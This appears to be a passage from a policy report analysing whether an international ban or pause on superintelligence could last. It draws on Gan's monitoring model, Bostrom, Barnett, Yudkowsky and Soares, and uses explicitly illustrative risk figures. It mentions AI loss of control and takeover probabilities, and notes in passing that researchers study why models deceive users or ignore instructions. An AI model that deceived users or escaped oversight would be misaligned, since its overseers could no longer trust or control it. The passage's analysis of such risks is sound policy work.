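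Forgetting also weakens a ban, because a successful ban prevents the disasters that would remind people why they wanted it. After 50 years, the politicians paying for inspections will have grown up without experiencing the danger, and they'll have other uses for the money. The rules may also look increasingly out of date. Elkins and colleagues point out that the German constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. A treaty written around the chips of 2025 could look just as dated.

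### A model in which time runs out

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how growing computing power affects an agreement. In the model, two countries have agreed to pause the development of frontier AI for 36 months, and one is six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and both keep adding computers, so their computing power doubles every six months.

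Each government worries that the other will resume development in secret. If the weaker country starts a secret project on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because about 81% of its progress at first comes from learning from the leader's work, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. A secret project that begins later has more computers, so it catches up in less time even though the gap is the same.

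Inspections have to find the project before it catches up. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if the other side discovers the cheating in time. With these numbers, cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery in time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, and faster inspections cost more. A country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

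| Month of the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Worth paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

After 18.9 months, the time a cheater needs to catch up falls below 6.9 months and the cost passes 1.5. From then on, the two governments gain too little from the agreement to pay for the inspections it needs.

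The date when the agreement stops being worth keeping depends heavily on the assumptions. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement is worth keeping until month 31.8, and at twice the cost the countries never sign. The date comes earlier, at month 10.9, if a government needs two months to respond after it discovers cheating, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If the rival is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement would never be worth signing at the original monitoring cost.

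Some terms in an agreement can delay the date. Gan estimates that a joint pause becomes about a third less dangerous if both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it. The pause is then worth more to both, and the date moves to month 25.5.

Gan chose 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 for illustration, and warns that the resulting dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. Yet in the model, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months and was overtaken could still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. A permanent ban has no scheduled restart, so a leader that kept to it would never regain its lead.

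The bigger problem for a permanent ban is that Gan's standard is low. A 32% chance of discovery is enough that either government would expect to lose by cheating, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. On these figures, self-interested governments would fund enough inspection to discourage cheating but not enough to reliably stop it.

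The result depends on computing power continuing to grow. If growth stopped, the time a cheater needs to catch up would no longer shrink, and the agreement would not eventually fail for this reason. A ban that restricted only training runs would not prevent that time from shrinking, but one that also capped the number of chips could. Better algorithms would then shorten it again, even with the cap in place.

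### Whether every possible technology gets built

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general version of the idea that technical pressure eventually overcomes bans. His technological completion conjecture holds that unless people effectively stop doing science and developing technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Under this conjecture, governments can change the order and timing of these capabilities through what they fund or forbid, but they can't change which ones people eventually obtain.

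If the conjecture is true, a permanent ban on superintelligence can work only if technological development stops almost everywhere. Banning one technology doesn't stop research in other fields. Neuroscientists might discover how the brain learns so efficiently, or physicists might invent a cheaper kind of computer, and either could make superintelligence easier to build even if nobody is trying to build it.

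Bostrom calls this a conjecture because it could be false. Some technologies might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop. People might also keep developing other technologies and never build a particular one, as would happen under a successful permanent ban. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would therefore assume the conclusion.

The conjecture is more useful for seeing what a permanent ban requires. While development continues, the chance that someone builds the forbidden technology has to keep shrinking even as the tools for building it improve. The conjecture also includes no dates, so it would still be true if a ban held for ten thousand years and then failed.

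### Whether a ban could last too long

Barnett worries about the opposite outcome, an indefinite pause on advanced AI, and in 2023 he put the chance of one at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

He divides past moratoriums into those that governments soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. Scientists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and later resumed it, and the 2014 American moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous also ended. The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958, by contrast, led to the treaty of 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. The nuclear case fits his division less neatly than the others, because the moratorium lapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, before governments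 agreed on the stronger treaty.

A government could also create an indefinite pause without announcing one. Barnett notes that building a nuclear power plant is legal in the United States, but regulators have tightened the requirements so much that capacity has barely grown since 1990.

He thinks the growing stock of unused computing power would make a pause harder to end. If lifting the pause might let AI leap ahead almost overnight, a cautious government will prefer to extend it, and each extension makes the possible leap larger. People who fear for their jobs or like things as they are would also support extending it.

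He thinks the harms of a pause grow with its length while the benefits shrink, because each extra year of safety research adds less than the one before. People would go without the wealth and medical advances that AI might bring. Governments might need something like a global police state to maintain a ban on cheap AI for more than a few decades, and the effects of such a state could outlast the ban. He points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

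Barnett also argues that no such pause could last without that degree of control. Countries can't even agree to get rid of tax havens, he says, and the rewards for breaking an AI ban would be much larger. He therefore expects a pause both to become entrenched and to fall apart. These predictions are compatible because, over time, governments may become less likely to repeal a ban while other people become more able to evade it.

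### A risk that falls and then rises

Engineers call this combination a bathtub curve. Many machines fail soon after they leave the factory because of manufacturing faults. The ones that survive run reliably for years, until their parts wear out.

A ban might follow a similar path. Suppose the political risk starts at 2% a year, while the rules are new and the industry is fighting them, and shrinks by about 10% a year. The technical risk starts at only 0.05% a year but doubles every 20 years. The hazard rate after t years is then

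2% × e^(−0.1t) + 0.05% × 2^(t/20)

| Age of the ban | Political risk | Technical risk | Total yearly risk | Chance of surviving until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 2.00% | 0.05% | 2.05% | 100% |
| 10 years | 0.74% | 0.07% | 0.81% | 88% |
| 20 years | 0.27% | 0.10% | 0.37% | 83% |
| 35 years | 0.06% | 0.17% | 0.23% | 80% |
| 50 years | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.30% | 77% |
| 100 years | almost 0 | 1.60% | 1.60% | 52% |
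| 150 years | almost 0 | 9.05% | 9.05% | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a good start can mislead. The total risk falls for 35 years, so an official looking back after three decades could reasonably believe that the ban was on course to last forever. It would have an 82% chance of doing so if the political risk were the only one. With the technical risk included, it is certain to fail eventually and will probably do so within about a century.

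Spending to keep the risk from rising again is most useful when the risk is lowest, in year 35, but unfortunately that is also when the danger looks smallest. If governments could stop the technical risk from rising after that year, by freezing the number of chips and somehow halting progress in algorithms, the yearly risk would settle at about 0.17%, and the ban would have a half-life of about 400 years from that date.

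Counting violations would show far too late whether a ban grows stronger or weaker with age. At a breach rate of 5% a year, inspectors would expect only one or two breaches in 25 years. If the rate then halved, they would expect fewer than one in the next 25, and they could not distinguish that improvement from luck.

Governments could learn more by testing the ban. Each year, a treaty organisation could hide 20 small computing sites from its inspectors and record how long they took to find each one. After five years it would have 100 results, enough to tell whether inspectors were finding 70% or 90% of the sites within a year. It could also ask successive small teams of engineers, working under tight security, to figure out from public information how they would build a banned system. If each new team got further than the last, know-how would be spreading faster than the ban was erasing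 it.

The technical risk is easier to follow from the outside. Governments could publish the lowest known cost of reaching a given level of AI performance, the number of organisations able to pay it, and the time a secret project would need to finish. If the cost halved every few years, they would know long before anybody broke the ban that the pressure on it was growing.

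## Bans that need to last only long enough

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a ban on superintelligence couldn't last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page on their book's website, they argue that with enough time, researchers would find much more efficient ways to build AI, or some rogue actor would get round the ban. They don't want it to last forever either, because they hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

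A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year is certain to fail eventually, but it has about an even chance of lasting 69 years, and Yudkowsky and Soares may need it for only a few decades. It has to last only until an **exit**, a condition under which people no longer need the ban, for example because they can build the technology safely. This is much easier than reaching existential security, which requires the total risk to stay low forever.

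### What could make the ban unnecessary

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer a ban on superintelligence to last until biotechnology can produce smarter researchers. They think today's scientists depend too much on trial and error to get the first superintelligence right. The new researchers would have to be clever enough never to expect an engineering project to finish on time and under budget unless it really would.

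This could take decades if it means editing embryos, because the children would have to grow up and train as scientists. Even a programme that started in year five would have few researchers before about year 30. Governments would also have to lift their bans on heritable genome editing before they could safely lift the one on AI. A method that worked on adults would avoid both problems.

Others, including Barnett and Scher, put their hopes in safety research, which might also take decades.

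Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China put AI chips under joint inspection, has to hold for only about ten years. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies stop training for a while, then resume under rules that make them publish their algorithms. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that AI systems help with the safety research as they become better aligned, meaning that their goals come closer to what people intend. At a 1% yearly chance of failure, an agreement like this would have about a 90% chance of lasting ten years.

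### The chance of lasting 30 years

If the exit takes 30 years, a ban with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 97% chance of lasting that long. The chance falls to 74% if the yearly risk is 1%, and to 21% if it is 5%.

Nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough, so it may be more realistic to let the exit arrive at random. Suppose it arrives at a rate of e per year and the ban fails at a rate of h per year. Whichever happens first settles the matter, and at every moment the odds between them are e to h. The chance that the exit comes first is therefore

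e / (e + h)

If an exit comes at random and takes 30 years on average, its rate is 3.3% a year. A ban with a 1% annual failure rate then lasts until the exit 77% of the time, compared with 74% for an exit fixed at 30 years. The random exit does slightly better because it sometimes comes in the first few years. Early exits help fragile bans most, and at a 5% failure rate the chance of lasting long enough nearly doubles, from 21% with a fixed date to 40% with a random exit.

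If the plan requires children to grow up, it makes little sense to count on an early exit. The last column of the table therefore assumes that no exit is possible for the first 20 years and that one then takes another ten years on average.

| Yearly chance of failure | Exit after exactly 30 years | Exit at random, after 30 years on average | No exit for 20 years, then 10 more on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
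| 0.1% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% | 77% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% | 40% | 24% |

It may also be impossible to make superintelligence safe, in which case the ban would have to last forever. A ban with a constant chance of failure will eventually fail, so if there is a 20% chance that superintelligence can never be made safe, the 77% falls to 62%.

### Whether a ban that may fail is worth having

A ban that collapses could leave the world worse off than if governments had never tried one. Whether the attempt is still worthwhile depends on three risks of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 50% if developers build superintelligence now, 10% if they build it after a successful exit, and 60% if somebody builds it after the ban collapses. If the ban has a chance q of reaching the exit, the total risk is

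q × 10% + (1 − q) × 60%

The total risk is below 50% whenever q, the chance that the ban reaches the exit, is above 20%. If q is 74%, the ban lowers the total risk to 23%, even though it fails about a quarter of the time. If q is 21%, the total risk is about 49%, so the ban hardly helps.

With these figures, a ban can be worth having even if it will be needed for a long time. Its chance of lasting stays above 20% for 160 years if the yearly chance of failure is 1%, but for only 31 years if the yearly chance is 5%.

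The general break-even point is

(C − N) / (C − X)

where N is the risk of building the technology now, X the risk after an exit and C the risk after a collapse. All the percentages here are invented, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

| Case | Risk now | Risk after an exit | Risk after a collapse | Chance of reaching the exit needed to break even | Total risk if that chance is 74% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
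| Original example | 50% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 23% |
| A collapse is no worse than building now | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| A collapse is much worse | 50% | 10% | 80% | 43% | 28% |
| A collapse is always catastrophic | 50% | 10% | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Waiting achieves little | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| The danger is low to begin with | 10% | 5% | 20% | 67% | 9% |

In the last row, the ban removes less danger, so the harm that could follow its collapse matters more. People who think superintelligence is fairly safe can reasonably reject a ban that would be worth having if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, even if they agree with him about how long it would last.

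### What a collapse would be like

Critics have two main reasons to think that superintelligence would be more dangerous after a failed ban than it is today. One is that the most reckless developers might be the first to build it. A ban stops careful developers first, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that it could push the work underground or towards less scrupulous groups and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could also move the work from companies to armies. A secret project would have little outside scrutiny, and fear of discovery would give its developers a reason to hurry.

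This applies to breaches more than to lapses. If a major power openly left the treaty, the companies that restarted could be the ones building AI now. In the earlier example that combined the two dangers, breaches accounted for 0.5 points of the yearly risk and lapses for 0.67. If a secret violator has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, while developers working during a lapse have the same 50% chance as today, the average risk of catastrophe after a failure is 67%, and the ban breaks even at a 30% chance of reaching the exit.

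Today's developers aren't a very reassuring alternative, because they are racing too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing laboratories that take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Under a common rule chosen to serve all three best, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%, though Gan took the 75% from another group's example.

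Each laboratory in the model hurries because it wants to win the market and bears only part of the danger it creates. If one slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way. So if governments lifted the ban and simply let the race resume, the risk might not fall to 10%. They would still need to control the pace.

The other reason to fear a collapse is that unused computing power builds up during the ban. If the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years, the same money buys about 4,000 times as much after 30 years. A developer could then go from weak systems to extremely powerful ones without the intermediate steps that others might have learned from. In the worst case Bostrom describes, the ban holds until a dangerous system can run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control it.

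AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which shares its authors with Plan A, warns that unused computing power could produce a very fast takeoff (a rapid climb to superhuman AI) once an international agreement dissolved. It therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to keep either side from racing ahead with the chips it had accumulated.

An overhang is less of a problem if the ban ends as planned, because governments can limit how much of the available computing power developers use. Gan calculates that if computing power quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for research that would previously have taken half. It can follow the original schedule and use the remaining computers for safety work. If the ban collapsed, nobody could enforce that division.

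### Whether safety research would stall

Waiting helps only if people use the time to make superintelligence safer. Critics argue that researchers learn by testing their ideas on powerful systems, so a ban on those systems would leave them with theories they couldn't check.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after somebody builds the first AGI, because researchers could then study the real system, test controls on it and use its abilities in their research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pace before AGI, and then very slow progress. He therefore often favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

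Bostrom's pause would be difficult because somebody must already have built AGI, and everyone must then resist the temptation to use it. A permanent ban aims to keep the world from ever getting that close. Bostrom's fast and slow phases are also assumptions, and nobody has measured how much safety research would speed up.

Researchers would still have models to study during a ban. The MIRI draft keeps existing models in service, and the systems of 2026 can already carry out long tasks and write most of the code at some AI companies. Researchers could learn a good deal from them about why a model deceives its users or ignores instructions, but they would have no way to know how much of that would still apply to a superintelligence.

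Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the timing of a pause matters. In one version, safety research becomes three times as productive as AI reaches its highest level, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. A one-year pause works best about nine months into the final climb to superhuman AI, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%. An immediate pause lowers it to 30%. An early pause would become useless only if early research lost much more of its value.

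Research meant to make a ban unnecessary can also weaken it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that long before anyone fully understands today's models, partial understanding would let people build far more efficient AIs that they still couldn't control. In the formula above, such research raises both the exit rate e and the failure rate h. If it doubled e from 3.3% to 6.7% but also raised h from 1% to 3%, the chance of reaching the exit would fall from 77% to 69%. This is one reason to prefer smarter humans as an exit, though smarter humans might also be better at evading the ban.

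### The danger of standing still

A ban that stops new development leaves existing AI in use. Gan's distinction between state hazard (from keeping a system in use) and step hazard (from moving to a stronger one) helps show when it is safe to wait. The model covers the same path to superhuman AI as the racing model. At full speed, that path takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control.

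The reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of pause is about

m × A − w

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current system for another month. At the start of the period, m is about 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard.

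Later, A shrinks because less danger lies ahead, while w grows because the current system is more dangerous. From about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds more risk than it removes. Near the end, keeping the system for a month carries a more than 40% chance of catastrophe.

The model therefore implies that stopping early is better, while the systems left in use are weak. Scher and colleagues add that states probably don't yet have large secret AI facilities, but may build them once they see what is at stake.

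Extending Gan's model to a ban lasting decades, which it wasn't built for, shows why safety research matters even when the initial danger is small. If the model's weakest system were kept for 30 years with no safety progress, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 57%. If research removed 8.3% of the remaining hazard every month, the chance would be under 3%. A ban that began before AI could fully automate software engineering would start from an even lower hazard.

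In the model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. This lowers the risk only if the danger of each advance depends on its size, not its speed. People who worry about an overhang think that speed itself is dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if they are right.

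The AI Futures Project offered the 75% risk and the 18 months as an example, and guessed that careful regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. Gan then treated that regulation as a one-year pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the model would produce the 40%. So the model isn't evidence that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%.

Other forecasts are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. A given delay has less benefit if the risk is lower.

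### What waiting costs

Bostrom's main objection is that people die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, or nearly 1.9 billion in 30 years. A safe superintelligence might cure many of these diseases and perhaps ageing itself. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon can be sensible, but the patient may die first.

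He starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, he assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it gives people more expected years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

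This holds for any x below about 97%. On these assumptions, a permanent ban shortens people's lives on average unless the danger is close to certain.

A temporary ban does better, but the wait has to be fairly short. Suppose again that the risk is 50% now and 10% after the exit, and that the ban is certain to hold. With Bostrom's lifespans and a constant yearly death rate, building now gives a person alive today an average of 700 more years. Waiting ten years gives about 990, because the lower risk outweighs the deaths during the wait. Waiting 30 years gives about 616, because more than half of the people alive today would die first. A ban longer than about 25 years leaves them worse off, on average, than building now.

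A ban can cut the total risk of catastrophe by more than half and still leave people alive today worse off overall. In Bostrom's own calculations, where safety improves gradually, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the danger starts very high and falls slowly.

These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the remaining lifespan only from 40 years to 60, building it now at a 50% risk would give an average of 30 more years of life, and waiting 30 years would give about 47. Better medicine during the ban would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom points out that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay could do less harm than a ten-year delay does now.

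Bostrom also counts only people who are alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who cares equally about people not yet born would see the choice very differently, because a catastrophe would prevent all of their lives, while a 30-year delay would prevent hardly any. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on that view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

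A ban on superintelligence does not have to stop all progress. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that the economy would still roughly double every year under Plan A. But Plan A allows much more powerful AI than the MIRI draft, so it would also leave more danger while the ban lasts.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed for longer to engineered diseases and other dangers from new technologies, which a safe superintelligence might have prevented. A delay therefore tends to help if AI accounts for a large share of the total risk and to hurt if it accounts for a small share.

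With the percentages in the original example, the other dangers would have to exceed 1.4% a year before the ban did more harm than good, even if building superintelligence now would remove all of them at once. At 0.1% a year, they would amount to about 3% over 30 years and raise the total risk from 23% to about 25%.

### When to lift the ban

Waiting for superintelligence to become perfectly safe would be a mistake, because the ban could fail first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-time risk of building advanced AI against the other dangers that build up while people wait. In this model, the best time to build it is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI only by as much as another year of waiting would add in other risks. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI.

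Each extra year of waiting also gives a ban another chance to collapse. Suppose lifting the ban today would carry a 12% risk of catastrophe. If governments wait a year, there is a 1% chance that the ban collapses, raising the risk to 60%, and a 0.1% chance that some other catastrophe happens first. These two possibilities add nearly 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. Governments should keep waiting if they expect a year of research to cut the 12% risk to 11%, but not if they expect it to fall only to 11.7%.

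This assumes that governments can estimate the risk and act on the estimate. They could easily disagree about whether Barnett and Scher's condition of "justified confidence" has been met. A government that is behind in AI may want the ban to continue, and one that is ahead may claim to be confident too soon. Bostrom fears that a pause presented to the public as brief could become permanent even after the reason for it had gone.

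That kind of delay is dangerous when the ban is fragile. Suppose researchers find a safe way to build superintelligence in year 30, but governments take another 20 years to agree that it is safe. If the ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, those 20 years lower its chance of lasting long enough from 74% to 61% and raise the total risk in the original example from 23% to 30%. A treaty could shorten the delay by specifying at the start what evidence of safety would be enough and who would judge it.
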